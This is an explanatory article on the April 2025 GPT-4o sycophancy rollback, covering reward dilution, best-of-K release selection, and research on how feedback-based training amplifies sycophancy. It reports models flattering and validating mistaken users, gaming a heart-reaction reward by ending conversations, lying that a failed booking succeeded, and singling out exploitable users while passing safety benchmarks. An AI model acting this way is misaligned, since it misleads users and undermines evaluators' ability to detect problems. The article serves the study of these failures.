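OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and users quickly complained that it had become absurdly flattering. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot responded that the plan had potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) bases its account of the update on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

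Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI responded late on Sunday, April 27, by changing the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

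### What changed, and what the tests showed

In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, on May 2, it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can also favor agreeable responses, so the new reward probably amplified the shift.

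Before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version, also looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone discussed its sycophancy among themselves. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update based on the users' response.

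OpenAI's A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the reward came from. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the reward and the tests.

### How a third reward can flip the sign

Let the feature be agreement with a mistaken user, which is 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it corrects the mistake. Suppose one existing reward has a slope of +0.4 on this feature and the primary reward has a slope of −0.5. With equal weights, the slopes sum to −0.1, so training slightly discourages agreement. Adding a third reward with a slope of +0.3 and the same weight raises the sum to +0.2, so training now encourages agreement even though the first two rewards have not changed.

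If the model agreed with mistaken users 20 percent of the time before training, the e^(reward/β) formula with β at 0.5 gives these results for otherwise equal responses:

| Rewards in the sum | Net slope | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| First two | −0.1 | 17% |
| All three | +0.2 | 27% |

The sign flips once the third reward's weight exceeds one third. With the third reward at full weight, the developer would have to raise the primary reward's weight from 1 to 1.6 to get back to −0.1.

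A counterweight can also lose influence to a reward that is neutral on agreement. If the developer rescales the weights to add up to 1, a neutral third reward moves the slope from −0.05 to −0.03, which weakens the net penalty on agreement but doesn't reverse it. Reversing it takes an uneven reduction, such as cutting only the primary reward's weight from 1 to 0.7, which gives 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05. OpenAI's description fits either case, because the company has not said what the primary signal measured or how much weight each reward had.

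Testing the changes one at a time could miss the problem even if their effects simply add. If three changes each add 0.04 to a slope of −0.1, any one of them alone leaves it at −0.06, but all three together raise it to +0.02.

### How far the explanation can be trusted

The dilution explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which has not published an ablation (a set of training runs that leave out one change at a time). Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more definite account, saying internal teams had found that training put too much weight on exchanges users liked. But this account comes from the same internal investigation, and it doesn't separate the new reward's direct effect from the old reward's loss of influence. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

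The way the company chose which version to release may also have contributed. Engineers made many candidates, kept a handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores, and picked the one that did best with users. This is best-of-K selection with user approval as the proxy, and it could have favored a sycophantic candidate even if no training reward favored sycophancy.

It is also doubtful that the counterweight was working before April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version, from late March, as sycophantic too. The net slope may therefore have been positive already, in which case the update strengthened an existing bias rather than changing its direction.

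### User approval as one reward among several

The closest public experiment comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, on a response. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the reward weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying the weight on Love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

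| Weight on Love | Helpfulness's share of total weight | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in Love reactions is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from under 1 percent to about 19 percent. The models also exploited the reward, as the "bye" column shows. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the models learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues had made sure beforehand that the Love reward barely correlated with length, and length hardly changed.

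The Love model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to offset this bias. Safety scores still fell, by similar amounts at both Love weights.

This dilution differs slightly from the kind in a weighted sum, because each reward had its own set of prompts and the scores were never added up for a single response. Han and colleagues attribute the losses to competition for a limited amount of optimization. They didn't measure agreement with mistaken users, so the experiment supports OpenAI's general account but doesn't test the part about sycophancy. They suggest a remedy, which is to count the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, much like the gate that protected correctness from brevity, but they had not tried it.

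Thumbs-up ratings have similar faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, finds that users typically give them at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Users also tend to skip a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so a model trained on their ratings learns to score a wordy answer above a useful question. The Meta team decided not to use such models as rewards in reinforcement learning, but kept them as extra scores for ranking sampled responses.

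One of the team's updates had failed, and an A/B test did catch it. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's responses higher 70.7 percent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. A second signal can be useful in this way even if its bias isn't equal and opposite to the first's.

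### When the average reward points the right way

A reward can oppose agreement on average and still increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for a policy that reaches the optimum under a KL penalty. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that agree with the user's mistake before training. Let m(agree) and m(correct) be the averages of e^(reward/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, and m(all) the average over both. Then

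change in agreement = p(1 − p) × [m(agree) − m(correct)] / m(all).

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost never agrees with a given mistake will barely change under moderate optimization. The bracketed term depends on the whole distribution of rewards, because the exponential gives the highest scores extra weight.

Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 95 percent of agreeing responses score 0.5 and the other 5 percent score 3. Agreeing responses average 0.625, so the reward seems to discourage them. With p at 20 percent and β at 2, agreement falls to 18 percent. With β at 0.5, which means stronger optimization, agreement rises to 43 percent because training shifts probability toward the few agreeing responses that score 3. A counterweight that works under light optimization can therefore fail under stronger optimization, even if the rewards stay the same.

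The direction of the bias also varies by prompt. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

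They trace the bias to the people who compare responses, and conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. That person may share the mistake and like to see it confirmed. Thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture on these ratings.

### Corrections for sycophancy

The same paper derives the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

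penalty for agreeing = β × ln[m(agree)/m(correct)], or zero if this is negative.

The penalty applies only when the user is wrong. In the three-reward example, it equals the net slope, 0.2, and returns agreement to 20 percent. In the example with a few very high scores, it is 0.56 at β = 0.5, even though the average reward already favored correction. Among all policies that agree no more than the starting model did, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would have produced. It does not reduce sycophancy already present in the starting model.

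Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement score. The penalty also depends on detecting agreement, which is harder when users imply a belief without stating it, as they often do. A policy could learn to avoid open agreement while leaving the false premise unchallenged, and a weak detector would not penalize this.

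*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of bias substitution, in which a correction replaced one exploit with another that was harder to notice. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. In one setting a booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking at all.

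In Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations, adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, though it improved scores on safety benchmarks. In another run, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and behaved well with everyone else, and its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, so the results are better evidence that these problems can occur than of how often they do.

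OpenAI later added a reward signal to counter sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

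These are large reductions, and the measurements on real traffic make it less likely that the model had merely learned the test set. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the reward also measured the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found the new model colder. That could be a side effect of the penalty if warm replies also tend to be agreeable, but OpenAI has published no comparison that would settle it.

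### Changes to release tests

In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems, including those involving personality and deception, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to test some updates with volunteers.

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, as the GPT-5 figures show. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added test sets for related risks, including emotional reliance on the chatbot. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's reasoning version gave acceptable responses on 95.5 percent of the difficult emotional-reliance conversations, up from 78.5 percent for GPT-5.1, while the instant version stayed at about 94 percent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18.

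OpenAI has also begun to pair these tests with early measurements on real traffic. It says the fixed tests concentrate on near-worst cases, often very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, while the traffic measurements show how common a problem is and whether users' behavior is changing. OpenAI also had real-traffic data in April 2025, but that data showed only whether users liked the responses, not whether the model was right to agree with them.
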